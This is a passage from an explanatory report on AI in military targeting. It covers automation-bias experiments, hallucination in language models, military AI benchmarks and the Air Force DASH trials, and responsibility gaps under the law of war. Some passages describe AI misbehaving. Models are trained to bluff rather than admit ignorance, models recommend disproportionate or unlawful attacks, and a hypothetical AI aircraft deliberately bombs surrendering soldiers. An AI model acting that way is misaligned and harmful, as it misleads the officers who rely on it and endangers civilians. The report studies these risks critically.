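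The researchers measured automation bias using only the AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check that advice.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
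| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, in trials that had it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a regression, a statistical model, that covers only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it. About half the advice was wrong, so leaving out the trials with right advice roughly doubles the rates. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The regression's uncertainty ranges, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, do not overlap.

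The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, but found no significant difference. They also conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But they counted every failure to change an answer after correct advice as a rejection. If only about half the trials had correct advice, rejections in 45 percent of all trials would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. The count therefore probably includes many people who had nothing to reject because their first answer already matched the system's advice. The researchers acknowledge a related problem, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

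The cadets' attitudes fit the main result. They were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits, but more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while civilians clearly leaned towards agreeing. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was "extensively tested" as when it was still in training, a distinction that made almost no difference to civilians. A good targeting officer should take into account how thoroughly a tool has been tested.

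### What could explain the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and making decisions under pressure makes its cadets less prone to automation bias, but they say they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, so attendance was not randomly assigned. The cadets were also mostly men, studied science or engineering more often than the civilians did, and all attended one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries.

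The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians answered in 2022, and by 2025 far more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is sound, but the experiment measured willingness to follow a machine as well as skill at identifying aircraft, and experience with chatbots could affect that willingness.

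Another possibility is that the cadets were better at the task. The civilians averaged 52 percent on the practice trials, barely better than chance on a choice between two answers. A person who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so calling this over-reliance seems harsh. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, although five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill. In the same regression, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. If training helped the cadets, their general military training may have helped more than their lessons about AI.

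The experiment could not test omission errors, because every participant who could revise an answer had first received advice. It also could not test the effects of months of success with a machine, because the median cadet finished in 12 minutes.

### Simulated drone strikes

Two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) produced far more deference. Participants saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, some with a symbol marking enemies and others with a symbol marking civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said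 that it could be wrong.

In the first experiment, with 135 participants in a lab, people reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent. In the second experiment, with 423 participants online, people reversed in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. People deferred almost as often to a robot that communicated through a text box as to an expressive humanoid. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more.

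Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to resemble real targeting. The evidence disappeared before the robot gave its assessment, so participants could compare that assessment only with their fading memory of what they had seen. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 percent. In the easier West Point rounds, by contrast, participants could check the wings and tail.

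At West Point, a person could follow wrong advice only after getting the first answer right. By a rough calculation that assumes first answers were as accurate in the test as during practice, cadets who had been right gave way to wrong advice about one time in ten, and civilians about one time in three. The test was harder than the practice, so the true rates were probably higher, but the cadets' rate would still be well below what Holbrook and colleagues found. This suggests, but does not prove, that people resist a machine better when they have something to check it against. An analyst who can open the original reports would then be better placed than one who sees only a score.

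Holbrook and colleagues also did not test a human adviser for comparison, so some of the deference they found may not have been specific to machines. In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm. Part of automation bias may be an ordinary willingness to take advice, in which case replacing the software with a confident human adviser would not remove it. Software can still do more damage because it can advise on many more targets in a day than a person can.

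None of these experiments set out to recruit serving officers. Kahn and colleagues describe theirs as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want similar tests on non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. The earlier surveys they cite of American military samples measured attitudes, and found both trust in AI and caution about how to use and oversee it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned a robot's moral authority, and none reported following it blindly.

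One participant in that study called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". This is only partly reassuring, because targeting software mostly supplies intelligence. An officer with this attitude might refuse to let a machine decide whether to strike a building but still believe its false report of what is inside. People may also not notice when they are deferring to a machine.

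### Why a better system can let more errors through

The research on complacency that Heller cites is evidence that people defer to machines because they are reliable, and other work supports this. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

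One likely reason is that checking becomes less rewarding. A reviewer who regularly finds mistakes because one nomination in ten is wrong can see that the work matters, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, the reviewer may go weeks without finding any. Hawley quotes an Army general's description of Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who seldom intervene also lose the skill to do it well and take longer to notice that something is wrong.

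If engineers fix the obvious errors first, those that remain may also be harder to see. Anna Rosalie Greipl warns in *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that users are likely to miss an error that matches their own assumptions. In her example, software that detects threats from the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was not in its training data. An officer who also finds the gait suspicious will see no reason to object.

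These effects could outweigh an improvement in the software. In an invented example, a system nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewers know the system is unreliable, so they check carefully and catch 90 percent of the errors, and 10 wrong targets pass. The military then buys a better system, which makes only 50 errors in 1,000 nominations. The reviewers come to trust it and catch only 70 percent of the errors, so 15 wrong targets pass.

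The number of errors that get past reviewers is E × (1 − c), where E is the number of errors the system makes and c is the share that reviewers catch. The new system halved E, but the share that reviewers missed tripled, from 10 to 30 percent. To let through no more errors than before, reviewers would have had to catch at least 80 percent.

The result depends on the numbers, and the experiments do not show how far catch rates fall in a real targeting staff. If the reviewers had still caught 85 percent, only seven or eight wrong targets would have passed, and the better system would have saved lives. A system that made five errors would be better than the old arrangement even if nobody checked its output. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still makes too many errors to go unchecked. Hawley places current automation in the "dangerous middle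 ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation.

The reviewers of the better system can rely on it too much without believing anything false about it. They may know that it is right about 950 targets in 1,000 and still check too little, given that a check takes a few minutes and a mistake can kill a family. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to monitor their computer, even though they have better reason to trust it.

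Constant suspicion also does harm. If the reviewers of the old system also threw out 90 of its 900 correct nominations, some of the rocket launchers they spared would later hit a town. A military that measures only how often its staff follow bad advice could push them towards rejecting good advice without noticing.

Kahn and colleagues are fairly hopeful that training can reduce automation bias. Hawley once shared some of that optimism, but now thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, however well they are trained. The West Point results do not refute him, because the cadets made ten decisions in quick succession and knew that each was a test, whereas a Patriot crew might watch a screen all day without knowing whether it would have to make a decision.

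## Hallucination

Trusting a system too much does harm only when the system is wrong, so the risk depends on what kinds of mistakes it makes and how easily a reviewer can spot them. A generative model hallucinates when it produces a plausible output that its sources or the facts do not support. Older targeting software, which followed fixed rules or sorted images, did not make this mistake.

The definition allows two tests. If an officer gives a model eleven reports and asks for a summary, a reviewer can compare the summary with the reports. If the officer asks for a missile's range without supplying a document, the reviewer has to compare the answer with the facts.

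An output can be true even when nothing in its sources supports it. Suppose a summary says there are rockets in a shed. None of the reports it summarizes mention them, but the shed happens to contain rockets. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which would exclude this lucky guess. But they note that another common definition covers any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. The broader definition suits targeting better, because a commander who struck the shed would have had no evidence to justify the strike.

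### Four errors that resemble it

People often use the word for four other errors, each of which needs a different remedy.

| Error | What goes wrong | Targeting example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model adds something that no source supports | A summary mentions rockets that appear in none of the reports | Compare each statement with its source |
| Stale data, faithfully repeated | The output matches the source, but the source is out of date | A database still lists a clinic as the barracks it used to be | Date the entries and look again before a strike |
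| Misclassification by an image recogniser | The software picks the wrong label from a fixed list | Software watching a drone feed labels a tractor as a tank | Get better images and test the software on local terrain |
| Skewed training data | The software learns a pattern that comes from how people chose or labelled its examples | Analysts had recorded most night-time gatherings as militant meetings, so the software flags a wedding | Correct the examples and retrain |
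| Overconfidence in a weak inference | The sources support a guess, but the output presents it as knowledge | Trucks visit a farm at night, and a summary calls the farm a supply depot. It is one, but the staff had too little evidence to know that | State the uncertainty and collect more evidence |

Comparing a summary with its source does not reveal that the source is outdated, because the two still match. Outdated data appears to have contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

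The false report about a Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded could fit in more than one row. If the analyst misidentified the cargo and the AI tool accurately repeated that mistake, the tool did not hallucinate, and checking its text against the analyst's notes would not have exposed the error.

The difference between hallucination and overconfidence is small. If a report says that a shed "possibly" holds rockets, a summary that drops "possibly" is overconfident, while one that adds a made-up second source confirming the rockets contains a hallucination.

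### Why language models hallucinate

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of writing to predict likely text. A sentence with the wrong date looks much like a sentence with the right one, so learning what people usually write does not fully teach a model which statements are true. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that this stage leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

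Their proof relies on the idea that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Suppose someone takes a set of statements, half valid and half erroneous, and sorts them by the probability that the model assigns to each. If the share sorted wrongly is *e*, the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

2*e* − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures poor calibration, which this stage of training tends to keep small. Each person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so for birthdays |V|/|E| is close to zero. If the model's probabilities misclassify 15 percent of birthday statements, at least about 30 percent of the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

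Language models make the most errors on rare facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can learn only from text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to make such errors on arithmetic or on facts that appear often. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat concepts that do not exist much as they treat rare ones.

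The training text may not mention what a particular shed contains this week, so a military has to supply the model with documents. This helps, but a model can also make mistakes about text it has been given. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although there is only one. A later model from the same company, which works through a problem in steps, counted correctly.

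In a second stage of training, developers try to make the model more useful and truthful, but training it to do well on the usual tests also trains it to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when it was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

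Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, but it could not summarise a new report. They propose changing the scoring so that it penalises abstaining less than a wrong answer.

### Where invented facts enter military work

Intelligence summaries are the most obvious place where hallucination could do harm. The author of a summary has to decide what matters in the documents, and the reader usually wants to avoid opening them. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists summarizing intelligence and translating communications among the uses that Microsoft's Copilot suggested. Translation is riskier in one respect, because an officer who does not speak the language cannot check the result. If a man on an intercepted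 call says he will bring pipes for the well, and the model translates this as "pipes for the launcher", the officer will see only a clear and alarming sentence.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) gives a real example from reports on computer attacks. A model presented the identifier of a software code change as the fingerprint of a malicious file. The string was in the source, but the model had invented its meaning. An analyst who searched the source for the string would have found it and might have checked no further.

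A model that drafts a course of action, or possible mission plan, might assign a refuelling aircraft that the unit does not have. A model that drafts a legal justification might cite an invented rule or falsely claim that residents received a warning. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, in which hallucination rates ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. Those models are now obsolete, but invented material still appeared in filings by prominent law firms in April 2026. The paper also warns that a model may accept a user's mistaken legal premise and build on it. If an officer asks for a justification for striking "the depot", a model may likewise accept that the target is a depot.

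### What researchers have measured

The most recent test on military material, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), concerns planning. It gave twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, ten to twelve documents on each of ten fictional crises. The documents, such as intelligence summaries, orders and legal annexes, included some unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. The models had to write a mission analysis, in which a staff sets out what it knows, what it assumes and what it must do, before anyone proposes a plan.

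Planning experts wrote 1,257 items for grading these briefs. About 12 percent of the items described a specific mistake, such as treating a moderately confident attribution as confirmed fact. Another AI model graded the briefs. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the models, briefs contained the listed mistake in 25.9 percent of cases where the experts had rated it detrimental and 28.3 percent where they had rated it critically detrimental. In the part of the brief that states known facts, the rate was 44 percent.

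The 44 percent is a share of the traps that the experts had anticipated, and many of the mistakes are overconfidence in a weak report, so it is not a hallucination rate. The grading model was not given the source documents, so it could not detect an invention that nobody had foreseen. When the researchers sorted the 31,882 cases in which a brief failed to include something required, they attributed 60.2 percent to plain omission and only 1.6 percent to incorrect or unsupported content. The second figure is only partly reassuring, because a brief could still have contained any number of false statements on matters that the items did not cover, and the grading would have missed them.

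The grading of mistakes was also the least reliable part of the test. Four trained planners graded a sample by hand, and a majority of them agreed on 42 items about mistakes. The published percentages imply that the planners found the mistake in about 7 of these and the grading model in about 19. The researchers blame confusing items, for which a "pass" meant the mistake was present. They corrected thirteen items before the main test, but the main figures could still be too high.

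*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in early 2026 on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. It scored each decision from 0 to 1, then repeated the test with part of the information removed or falsified. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 when 40 percent was missing and 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40 percent. Human planners would presumably also do worse with false reports, so the drop alone proves little. It is more worrying that the models tended to pick one of the conflicting reports and ignore the contradiction, and that when much of the information was missing, they often relied on a simple factor, such as troop numbers, without asking for clarification. Developers have released stronger models since.

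Neither test measures how often a model invents facts when summarising real intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on intelligence from public sources, found only one paper that directly measured hallucination in a system built for that work. Park, In and colleagues (2026) observe in *SALUTE* that existing defence tests mainly cover static knowledge or reasoning about scenarios, and seldom events as they develop. No armed force has published a hallucination rate for a language model in operational use.

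### The Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with its own staff in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In both the second and third rounds, held in Las Vegas in 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools, and military crews worked on the same kinds of simulated problems.

| | DASH 2, summer 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
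|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the best available weapon for an identified target | Write courses of action for problems spanning air, sea, space and cyber operations |
| Human speed | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Machine speed | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Human options judged viable | No figure published | 48% |
| Machine options judged viable | "On par" with humans overall; 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |
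| Officials on errors | Subtle mistakes, such as ignoring the weather | No hallucinations observed |

Public accounts of DASH 2 differ in tone. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official article by Henley, reported that the machines matched human accuracy after only two weeks of development, and that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the 70 percent figure above 90. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the machines' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The two accounts are compatible if the human options had as many faults, but the Air Force gave no figure for humans.

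In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without taking cloud into account. Despite the headline, this error was an omission rather than a fabrication. A reviewer comparing the tool's output with its sources would have found it only if they also knew that cloud blocks infrared.

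The machines appear to have done much better in DASH 3, though the 97 percent figure is for the best tool alone. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, as saying that his team "didn't observe hallucinations". The article doesn't give the other tools' results or the number of options used to calculate the percentages.

The conditions also favoured the software. Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately given the staff work outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and converted the written briefings into a form its software could use. Everyone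 worked from about 20 pages of prepared documents, which leaves less room for invention than thousands of contradictory reports would. The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH 2, and people added its effects by hand. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Later rounds have not filled the gaps. *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* covers an experiment in May 2026, after which Ohlund told DefenseScoop that decisions had become much faster but that data analysis was "ongoing". *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, by Henley, describes another round but gives no figure for viability or hallucination.

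### Distinction and proportionality

An invented fact can make a civilian building look like a lawful target, and even a low hallucination rate can produce many such errors. Suppose a model summarises the intelligence on 2,000 buildings, of which 100 have a military use, and correctly reports all 100. For 1 percent of the other 1,900, it invents a detail that makes the building look military. The resulting list of 119 targets includes 19 civilian buildings, or about one in six. That share depends heavily on how many of the 2,000 buildings are military to begin with, so it cannot be calculated from the hallucination rate alone.

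Hallucinations can distort the estimates of both military advantage and civilian harm in a proportionality assessment. A summary that misidentifies a seed warehouse as a rocket store inflates the expected military advantage. One that reports an evacuation that never happened lowers the estimate of civilian harm, so a lawyer may approve a strike that an accurate estimate would have ruled out.

The worst hallucination may be a false statement that someone has already checked the information. Staff who read "confirmed by a second source" could take it to mean that the verification that precaution requires has been done.

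Models can also recommend unlawful attacks without inventing anything. In a test by Li and colleagues, the best model's recommendations complied with the law in 92.0 percent of situations where a legal constraint applied, and the weakest small model's in 31.0 percent. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 percent. Li and colleagues found that violations occurred mostly because models failed to identify that a constraint applied. A summary that omits a nearby clinic would make such failures more likely.

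Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that untrained operators will struggle to tell a sound recommendation from a hallucination, because language models present even wrong answers in confident, well-structured sentences. A well-written paragraph can also leave out the date of the last observation without looking incomplete, whereas a database form would show the officer an empty box.

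### Human analysts invent things too

Defenders of these systems can reply that people also misstate what they have read. In DASH 3, the human staff often forgot or misremembered the briefing, whereas Ohlund said "the computer does not forget". Kalai and colleagues compare a hallucinating model to a student who bluffs in an exam. People are also poor at spotting fabrications. In an experiment described in the survey of open-source intelligence, professional threat hunters judged fake reports true as often as genuine ones, though only ten people took part.

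This reply could succeed by the comparative standard. A model that misstated its sources in one summary out of 200 would improve on an analyst who did so in one out of 50. But nobody has published that comparison for intelligence summaries, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs to compare with the models' briefs. DASH 3 comes closest, though it measured whether plans would work, not whether each statement in them was true.

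A model and a human analyst with equal error rates would not be equally safe. Renic argues that AI's unreliability may in some cases be no worse than people's but harder to locate and correct. An analyst who writes that a shed holds rockets can usually say which report the claim came from, or admit to having none. A model asked for its source may cite a report that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues also point out that, outside exams, people face consequences for bluffing. An analyst caught inventing a source may lose their job.

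## Opaque accountability and legal responsibility

A language model cannot be disciplined for its errors, so after a wrongful strike people look for a human to hold responsible. They may fail for two reasons. The first is opacity, which means they cannot find out why the system or the organisation produced the result. This can hide a guilty person. The second is a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which someone should answer but no one meets the conditions for being held responsible. The gap would remain even if investigators learned everything about the strike.

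### Where opacity comes from

Some opacity comes from the model. An engineer can read the rules in an expert system and correct a bad one, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, pointed out that its makers can only feed it test inputs and watch the results, so they cannot look up what it has learned or failed to learn. Researchers can now read parts of such a network, but far from all of it. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, add that if a system has changed since a strike, investigators may struggle to reconstruct how it worked at the time.

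Organisations are opaque too, because many people each do a small part of the work. Labellers mark the training images, engineers set a threshold, an official buys the product, an analyst forwards a nomination and a commander approves it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It arises even in software development, since teams write programs with millions of lines of code and no member knows the whole program.

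Governments also obscure accountability by classifying targeting procedures, the software and often the findings of their own inquiries. A family whose house was bombed may never learn whether a computer helped select it as a target.

These obstacles block different things that a victim's family may want, such as someone to blame, an explanation or money to rebuild their home. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish several problems that Matthias's term "responsibility gap" groups together. These include a culpability gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, and a public accountability gap, where citizens cannot get an explanation from their officials. A government could close one of these gaps without closing the other.

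| Source of opacity | Blame | Explanation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable model | Seldom blocked, because investigators can still judge what people knew and checked | Partly blocked: nobody can say why the model made the error, but staff can say what they did with it | Not blocked, if the state pays whatever the cause |
| Many hands | Often blocked, because each person's share looks too small | Slowed, but investigators with full records can piece the events together | Not blocked, because everyone in the chain of command acts for the same state |
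| Secrecy | Blocked in outside courts, though a military can discipline its own staff | Blocked for families and the public, though not for investigators with clearance | Often blocked, because claimants cannot prove whose strike it was or that it was unlawful |

The difficulty of interpreting an AI model may matter least for assigning blame, although it is what writers on military AI worry about most. Courts have always judged soldiers by what they saw, knew and could have checked, without examining how their brains reached a decision. They can judge an officer who used a neural network the same way. Secrecy does the most damage to outsiders, and governments could lift much of it. They have a real reason to hide how their software recognises a rocket launcher, because an enemy who knew would disguise its launchers, but that reason does not justify refusing to admit that a strike was a mistake.

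### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias argued, about machines in general, that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have control over what happens. With ordinary products, the operating instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning, because it changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody else controlled it.

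He also argued that such errors are unavoidable, because a machine that learns by trial and error will sometimes make mistakes. He did not want to ban these machines, which he thought society could not do without. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007), by contrast, concludes that armies should not use them. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has detected that they are surrendering and bombs them deliberately, for a reason such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues as follows.

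1. Justice in war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because they could neither predict nor control what an autonomous machine would choose.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
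5. So armies may not use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills.

### Testing the premises

Sparrow gives two reasons for his opening premise. First, if nobody will answer for killing enemies, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Second, if investigators cannot identify culprits, courts cannot prosecute war crimes, which would make wars worse.

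These reasons show that someone must answer for a death, but not that someone must be guilty of it. Suppose a gun crew fires at a real enemy position, and a shell with a hidden defect falls short and kills a farmer. Nobody has done wrong, but the commander can tell the farmer's family who ordered the fire and what the target was. Sparrow allows for this, since he asks that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". He also grants that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make such deaths normal.

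Sparrow compares the makers of an autonomous machine to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison suits a machine that keeps learning in the field, but if engineers fix a model before delivery, they can test the same version that the troops will use and be held responsible for tests they skipped. They still cannot foresee everything, because war will produce situations that no test covered. Sparrow adds that makers who disclose a weakness pass responsibility to whoever sends the weapon into battle anyway. In that case the commander is responsible, so there is no responsibility gap.

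His argument about commanders is the most contestable. He concedes that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk that shells will miss. He thinks real autonomy would be different, because orders would influence the machine's choices without determining them. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but don't understand enough to be held responsible for what they do.

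People blame commanders who use child soldiers for sending children into battle at all. A commander could be blamed in the same way for releasing a machine that nobody could control. Filler argues similarly in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a military may not use a system in a setting where it cannot reliably understand how the system will behave, and that those who authorise its use anyway are culpable. Sparrow could answer that the commander is guilty of recklessness in general, but that nobody is guilty of killing the particular prisoners the machine killed. That seems right, but it leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than the one he began with.

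It is also unclear which machines have the kind of autonomy he means. In 2007 he wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. AI agents that plan their own steps come closer to the autonomy he describes, but planning how to reach a goal set by someone else still falls short of choosing the goal.

Few people dispute the premise about machines. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. He argues that none of this would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling, so that they would owe it amends if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer avoid the loss of soldiers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument the "no appropriate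 subject of punishment" objection. Even if there were a good reason to punish a robot, an army destroying its own machine would probably do little for a bereaved family.

Sparrow's argument therefore works best against a weapon that makes its own choices and that its users do not understand. It is weaker against current weapons, because commanders can usually answer for deciding to use them. A responsibility gap can still arise when a well-tested weapon goes wrong in a way nobody could have expected, but Sparrow's conclusion requires such failures to be typical of the weapon, and they would be rare for most weapons.

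### When a person approves the strike

Sparrow thought that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He expected militaries to drop the requirement eventually, because battle would become too fast and an enemy could jam the link between a weapon and its operator.

Sparrow also saw that a person's approval might not be enough to make them responsible. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer analyses the radar data and displays each aircraft as an icon marked friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the computer for the facts. Sparrow asks whether anyone can hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong. His example describes decision support, which most militaries had little of when he wrote.

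Matthias explains that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or that works too fast for them to follow. One of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer where no specialist is available. Having a specialist check every diagnosis would solve the problem but make the software unnecessary.

A targeting officer is better placed than Sparrow's pilot to check what a system reports. The pilot has seconds and no other way to see what is in the sky, while the officer can often open the reports behind a nomination. If the officer has no time to read them, someone decided how fast the officer must work. This supports Filler's claim that any accountability gap created by AI results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. The claim is too strong, because an officer with plenty of time and good procedures can still make an honest mistake. But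 when an officer has 45 seconds for each target, superiors are largely responsible for what the officer does not know.

Human approval can also direct blame at the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation, where accident investigators kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She warns that courts may do the same with targeting staff. A military that wanted to protect its generals and suppliers could use a junior officer's signature on every strike to shift blame away from them.

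### A strike on a taxi firm

A hypothetical case shows how far existing law fills the gap. A system identifies a house as a militia's radio relay. It has confused two streets with similar names, and the aerial on the roof belongs to a taxi firm. A captain on the targeting staff sees a photograph of the aerial, a score of 94 out of 100 and a note that mentions two intercepted calls. Her colonel's procedure gives her four minutes to decide and does not require her to open the intercepts. She sincerely believes the house is a relay and approves the strike, which kills seven people.

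Six weeks earlier, an auditor had told the colonel in writing that the system gave the wrong address for one in twelve nominations. The colonel changed nothing and did not tell the captain.

To convict the captain of a war crime, prosecutors have to prove her state of mind as well as what she did. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. Knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists, or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events.

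| State of mind | What the captain would have to be thinking | Enough for a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent (*dolus directus*) | "This is a taxi firm, and I want to hit it" | Yes |
| Knowledge | "This is a taxi firm, and the strike will kill the people inside" | Generally yes |
| Recklessness (close to *dolus eventualis*) | "This may well be the wrong house, but I will approve it anyway" | Disputed |
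| Negligence | Nothing about the risk, though a careful officer would have seen it | No, though commanders face a stricter rule |

The dispute over recklessness matters for AI because people who use an imperfect system usually know that it makes mistakes. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, writes that war crimes require "willful" conduct and that lawyers usually take this to include recklessness. She cites a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross and a judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Bo, citing an ICC decision from 2008, takes the narrower view that crimes concerning the conduct of attacks require direct intent. Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that courts typically treat recklessness as insufficient, but cite scholarship that reads the ICC's rules as allowing *dolus eventualis*.

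The captain is not guilty on any of these views, because she meant to destroy a radio relay. Even an unreasonable mistake is a defence, as it is for the soldier who sincerely takes an ambulance for a tank. Such cases therefore do not depend on whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake, contrary to what Scharf and Bazzy suggest.

The colonel faces more legal risk because he had read the audit. If recklessness is enough, a prosecutor could argue that he foresaw strikes on the wrong houses and accepted them. The prosecutor might even argue that he had knowledge. If the staff approved 60 nominations after the audit and caught none of the errors, then at one error in twelve, about five would be at the wrong address. The chance of at least one wrong address would be 1 − (11/12)⁶⁰, or more than 99 percent. The colonel could then hardly deny knowing that, in the ordinary course of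 events, some strike would hit the wrong house.

A prosecutor could argue that a commander who knows a targeting system's error rate knows that some of its targets will be wrong. The commander's lawyer would reply that he did not know the system was wrong about the particular house he attacked. Every general in a long war knows that some attacks will go wrong, and the law does not treat them all as war criminals. No court has yet settled the point for a targeting system. But software makes the prosecutor's argument easier, because an audit gives an error rate and commanders seldom have one for their human analysts.

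### Command responsibility

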